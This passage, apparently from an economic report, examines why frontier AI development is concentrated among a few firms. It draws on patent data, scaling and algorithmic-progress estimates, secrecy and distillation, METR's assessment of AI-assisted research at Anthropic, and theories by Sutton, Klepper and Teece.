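The top patent owners still differ from the top frontier model developers when the count is limited to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. SoftBank, Tencent and the insurer Ping An own the most generative AI patents, and Google ranks seventh, according to *Top Generative AI Patent Trends in 2025* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* counted only 35 OpenAI filings worldwide as of late 2025, mostly for product features such as text editing rather than the basic design of models.

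Recent patent counts may rise, since patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, but the gap is probably too large for this delay to explain. Digital Science's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* quotes an IFI Claims manager who said some AI companies file only a few defensive patents or rely more on trade secrets. Google is the main exception, ranking near the top in both patents and models.

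### Choosing the technology to measure

The theory concerns innovators who face similar conditions. A bank that patents a fraud detector and a company that trains a general-purpose model both innovate in AI, but they need different knowledge and very different amounts of money. Frontier models are therefore better for studying why so few developers lead, while patents are better for studying how widely firms apply AI.

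Counting a narrower set of innovations also makes concentration look higher. The C4 of 49% for organic chemicals covers every patent in the class, and counting only record-breaking compounds might have given a much higher figure. A model is also a larger unit than a patent, because it combines many inventions, some of them from other firms. Comparing the 60% for models with the 49% for organic chemicals therefore does not show that AI is more concentrated.

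The contrast between patenting and model building within AI is more secure. Even in the broadest model count, which covers notable models in 2025, the top four's share is almost four times as large as in Montagna's patent data. AI patenting looks like Mark I, although returning applicants have become more important. Model building is closer to Mark II, because the same four developers made most of the models in both years and newcomers made few. The close contest among the leaders and Moonshot's rise from seventh to third in a year fit that pattern less well.

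## Whether the four conditions explain the concentration of frontier AI

The four conditions explain only part of the concentration of frontier AI. Opportunity is high, but rivals match most advances within months, and much of the accumulated knowledge moves between firms when staff change jobs. The cost of competing at the frontier explains at least as much. These judgements rest on measurements of models and a few company disclosures, not on an executive survey like PACE.

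### Moggi's argument from scaling

In *The AI Regime*, Moggi (2026) argues that concentration is inherent in the way developers now improve AI. They rely mainly on scaling, or training larger models on more data with more computation. Scaling takes so much capital that few firms can afford it. Those firms gain data, experience and infrastructure that help them train the next model. A frontier model also costs a great deal to train but little to serve to one more user, which favours a few large suppliers. Moggi expects concentration to last unless the returns to scaling fall or governments change who has access to compute and data. Firms that build applications on these models face lower barriers, so competition should continue there.

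Moggi does not test this interpretation statistically. Moggi also treats cost and accumulated knowledge as parts of one process, so the interpretation cannot show which of them keeps newcomers out.

One of its premises, Moggi's claim that Anthropic and Google DeepMind train each generation of models with systematically larger runs, looks doubtful. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A reply in backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, suggests that the largest Claude models used more. Sam McCandlish, who like Kaplan is a co-founder of Anthropic, said that a large part of the recent gains in capability came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

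### Opportunity: returns to compute and to better algorithms

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, separated the two sources of progress. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using results from 38 benchmarks, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the return to compute and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k at 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models within each generation share a training recipe. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from no improvement to a factor of 50.

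The best models improved by 0.55 units a year in total, so a little over half of that progress would have happened without any growth in training compute. Ten times as much compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units, about eight months of progress at the same pace.

Opportunity therefore looks high, but these figures cover only the final training run. They leave out the salaries and experiments that produced the better algorithms, so they do not measure the return on total research spending.

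Better algorithms may also help rich developers most. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements bring larger gains at larger scale. A small developer can therefore learn about such a method and still gain little from it.

Whether this favours concentration depends on how well leaders can protect their gains.

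### Appropriability: secrecy and the lag of open-weight models

Frontier developers rely heavily on secrecy. They usually keep their training compute confidential for competitive reasons, according to IT之家. When the evaluation organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

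The delay before open-weight models match closed ones roughly indicates how well secrecy works. The lags below were calculated for this report from the scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which run to December 2025. Each row shows an open-weight model that scored higher than all earlier ones.

| Open-weight model | Release in 2025 | Score | First closed model to score as high | Lag |
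|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January | 139.33 | o1 (17 December 2024) | 1 month |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 April | 139.34 | o1 (17 December 2024) | 4 months |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | 28 May | 141.74 | o1 (17 December 2024) | 5 months |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July | 145.26 | o3 (16 April 2025) | 3 months |

The lag looks longer when measured at a fixed date. In mid-December 2025, no open-weight model in the table had matched o3, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The one-month figure is also uncertain, because the margin of error on DeepSeek-R1's score is several points. If its true score were 136, DeepSeek-R1 would be level with o1-mini, which came out four months before it.

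OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive position, but DeepSeek soon published a comparable model, R1, and the method used to train it.

A short lag does not prove imitation, since a follower can make the same advance independently. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, is a more direct way to imitate, because a developer that sells access to a model also sells its outputs. DeepSeek did this with its own model, using R1's outputs to train smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families.

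Employees also take knowledge with them when they leave. Kaplan and McCandlish wrote a 2020 paper on scaling laws with colleagues at OpenAI, then helped found Anthropic. OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, founded Thinking Machines in 2025. California, where many of these companies are based, generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

Appropriability at the frontier therefore looks moderate at best. A leader can still stay ahead, but only by making each new advance before rivals match the last one.

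### Cumulativeness: using models to build models

Developers now use their own models for AI research, so one innovation can directly speed up the next. AP (2026) reported that METR found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) writes that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below 50% after accounting for the extra computing power that Anthropic would have had reason to give its faster researchers.

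The calculation uses a model in which the rate of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour includes work done by AI, and compute means the computing power used for experiments. If compute stays fixed, labour has to increase to about 3.5 times its original level to double the rate of progress. If compute doubles too, labour only has to double. A developer therefore gets much more from its past success if it can also pay for more experiments.

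Rivals can share this advantage once a developer sells access to its model, because they can use the model in their own research. The developer keeps an exclusive benefit only until release, or for as long as it holds back its strongest systems. METR's assessment also covers only one company, so it cannot show whether leaders are speeding up more than followers.

### The search for a "secret sauce"

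If knowledge accumulates inside firms, some developers should consistently get better results from the same compute. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its peers, though it cannot see their data.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such differences among 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They converted the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers), then estimated how much of the variation came from training compute, release period, developer and individual model.

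| Source of variation | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 32% for all models, 45% for ten major developers |
| Algorithmic progress shared by all developers | 3–10%, depending on the sample |
| Differences between developers | 14–34%, depending on the sample |
| Differences between individual models | 32–47%, depending on the sample |

Compute was the largest factor in the improvement of the best models. Between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best models in the first and last periods, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6% and estimated compute rose about 5,000-fold. In log-odds, compute added 2.9, which is more than the entire rise. Shared progress added 0.7 and developer differences 0.3, while model-specific factors subtracted 1.3. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no firm is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute.

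But the evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The compute figure for GPT-4.5, about 10^27.6 operations, is an outside estimate and at least 40 times what Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models. OpenAI's o1, which came out before GPT-4.5, scored 5 points higher on Epoch AI's index, so GPT-4.5 was not the most capable model when it was released. With reasoning models included, progress at the frontier depends less on scale, though compute is still the largest factor.

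In a check that drops the outside estimates, the last model becomes DeepSeek-V3, and compute adds 1.5 to the log-odds. This figure appears to be based on all 671 billion of the model's parameters, although DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of them to process each piece of text. Counting only those would make its training compute about 18 times smaller. With the same coefficient, compute would then add only about 0.5, less than the 0.7 from shared progress. Correcting such models throughout the data would also change the coefficient, so this calculation shows only how sensitive the result is.

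The estimates for individual developers do not show a clear advantage for today's leaders. Microsoft and Nvidia are estimated to be about 60 times as efficient as small developers, and OpenAI about 10 times. But the effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not statistically significant in the full sample. OpenAI's standard error implies a range from about a fifth to more than 500 times the efficiency of small developers.

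Some of the measured efficiency comes from distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text generated by OpenAI's models, and Nvidia made its Minitron models by shrinking a larger model and training the result on the larger one's outputs. The compute figures leave out the compute used to train the larger model. The apparent "secret sauce" may therefore be distillation, and in Microsoft's case the knowledge came from another firm.

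Efficiency also varies widely within firms. After allowing for release date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Specialisation and errors in the compute data may account for some of this spread, but it suggests that a developer's experience does not reliably carry over from one model to the next. Mertens and colleagues had too few models to track each developer's advantage over time, so they assumed it stayed constant. Their results therefore cannot show whether early leaders in efficiency stayed ahead, as cumulativeness predicts.

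### Knowledge base: published science and unpublished skill

Much of the basic science of AI is public. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and large companies have released their software libraries for anyone to use. Generic knowledge of this kind should favour established firms, which already have the staff to absorb it, but newcomers have been able to hire such staff.

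Unpublished engineering skill matters too. Mertens and colleagues compared the first model from a major developer to reach a modest score with the smallest one to reach it later, which needed about one-fiftieth of the compute. In log-odds, shared progress contributed 0.7 to this gain and developer-specific factors contributed 0.8, so the public and private parts were about equal. However, the later model was one of Nvidia's Minitron models, so distillation inflates the private part.

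This evidence does not fit neatly into the theory, which distinguishes basic from applied knowledge. Whether knowledge is published has more to do with appropriability. The knowledge base therefore does little to explain who leads in AI.

### Sutton: spending on quality

*Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), by the economist John Sutton, offers an explanation of concentration that does not depend on accumulated knowledge. In some industries, firms can attract customers by spending more on quality before they sell anything. As the market grows, they raise this spending, which leaves little room for additional firms.

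In a standard model, N equal firms compete for total sales of S, and each earns S/N² before paying a fixed entry cost of F. Firms enter until N = √(S/F), so a market four times as large supports twice as many firms.

Now let firms choose how much to spend on quality, with spending rising by γ% for each 1% improvement. In a large market, the number of firms settles where

(N − 1)²/N = γ/2

N is about 2.6 when γ = 2 and about 5.8 when γ = 8. It does not depend on the size of the market or the cost of reaching any particular level of quality. If algorithms make a given capability six times cheaper, firms spend the savings on a better model, and the market supports no more firms than before. Kaplan's figures on training compute are therefore compatible with money being the main barrier.

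The model leaves out buyers who prefer a cheaper, weaker product. It can explain why there are few leaders, but it does not predict which firms will survive or explain why OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have held the lead since 2023.

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra analyze the economics of the market for foundation models in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). They describe fierce competition among the leading developers but warn that economies of scale and scope could concentrate the market further.

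### Klepper and Teece: shakeouts and complementary assets

Steven Klepper explained why industries often attract many producers and then lose most of them in a shakeout. A large firm can apply an improvement to more output, so it has more reason to pay for research. Its lead grows until entry stops and smaller firms leave. AI developers face similar incentives, because one trained model can serve any number of users. But no shakeout is visible yet, since the number of developers within 10 points of Epoch AI's record did not fall in the year to August 2026.

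David Teece's 1986 article *Profiting from Technological Innovation* argued that when an innovation is easy to copy, the profits tend to go to the owners of complementary assets, such as factories or sales networks. In AI, the main complementary assets are data centres, cloud services and products with many users.

Jacobides and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of the Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, found such assets concentrated in a few large technology companies. These companies also supplied the computing power, led much of the research and used AI in their own products, which gave them data to improve it. The study described Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent as largely integrated from infrastructure to applications. It built on Malerba's work on sectoral systems, the networks of firms and institutions behind a technology, and drew on a survey and 37 interviews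 with executives.

Five years later, Google and Alibaba were the only companies on that list among the four developers with the most models in Epoch AI's table. The other two, OpenAI and Anthropic, obtained much of their computing power through partnerships with cloud companies. A frontier developer needs complementary assets but does not have to own them. Teece's theory may still be right about profits, because the owners of these assets can charge for access.

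### Access to chips

Developers can also be short of chips even when they have the money to buy them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which makes Chinese developers a useful comparison.

Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier despite US restrictions on chip exports. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with the original rules. In December 2025, the best Chinese model was almost 9 points behind the record on Epoch AI's index. By August 2026, Moonshot had narrowed the gap to about 5 points, which is equivalent to roughly four months of progress. Limited access to chips may help explain why no Chinese developer has taken the lead, but differences in spending or experience could also contribute.

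### What happens to rich newcomers

A well-funded newcomer's progress can help show whether the main barrier is money or knowledge accumulated inside the firm. The newcomer should catch up soon after buying enough compute if the barrier is money, but stay behind even with the same compute as the leaders if it is knowledge. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that a developer whose algorithms are one year out of date needs about 6 times the leader's compute to match it, or about 34 times if they are two years out of date.

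The table compares five developers using Epoch AI's scores. Meta is not a newcomer, but it shows how a firm with both money and experience has fared.

| Developer | Starting position | Distance from the record |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Founded in 2023 with very large funding | 1 point in July 2025, 6 points in August 2026 |
| Thinking Machines | Founded in 2025 by former OpenAI staff | About nine months behind OpenAI in July 2026 |
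| Moonshot | Founded in 2023, under chip restrictions | 7 points in July 2025, 5 points in August 2026 |
| Mistral | Founded in 2023 with less money than xAI | 2.5 points in July 2024, 19 points in April 2026 |
| Meta | Rich and experienced | 1 point in July 2024, 12 points in April 2025, 6 points a year later |

xAI is the clearest case for money. It built one of the world's largest AI computing clusters and came within about a point of the record a little over two years after its founding. Mistral's decline also fits, since it could not match the spending of the leaders. Money does not explain Moonshot's rise or Meta's fall. Knowledge accumulated inside the firm does no better, because it would have favoured Meta over both xAI and Moonshot.

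xAI also did not seem to train less efficiently than its older rivals. Among the larger models that Mertens and colleagues studied, its estimated efficiency was slightly higher than OpenAI's, though the difference was well within the margin of error.

Hiring complicates the test. xAI's founding team included researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Meta recruited heavily from rivals before its recovery. Both companies bought experience as well as compute, which suggests that knowledge accumulates more across the industry than inside each firm. If so, the theory gives less reason to expect concentration.

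An older case comes closer to testing the effect of money alone. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government-funded laboratory in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon-180B in September 2023. Its parameter and data counts imply about 4.5 times the training compute of Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released two months earlier. Falcon scored 111.3 on Epoch AI's index and Llama 2 scored 113.6. The margins of error overlap, but the extra compute brought no visible advantage. GPT-4, released six months before Falcon, scored 125.8.
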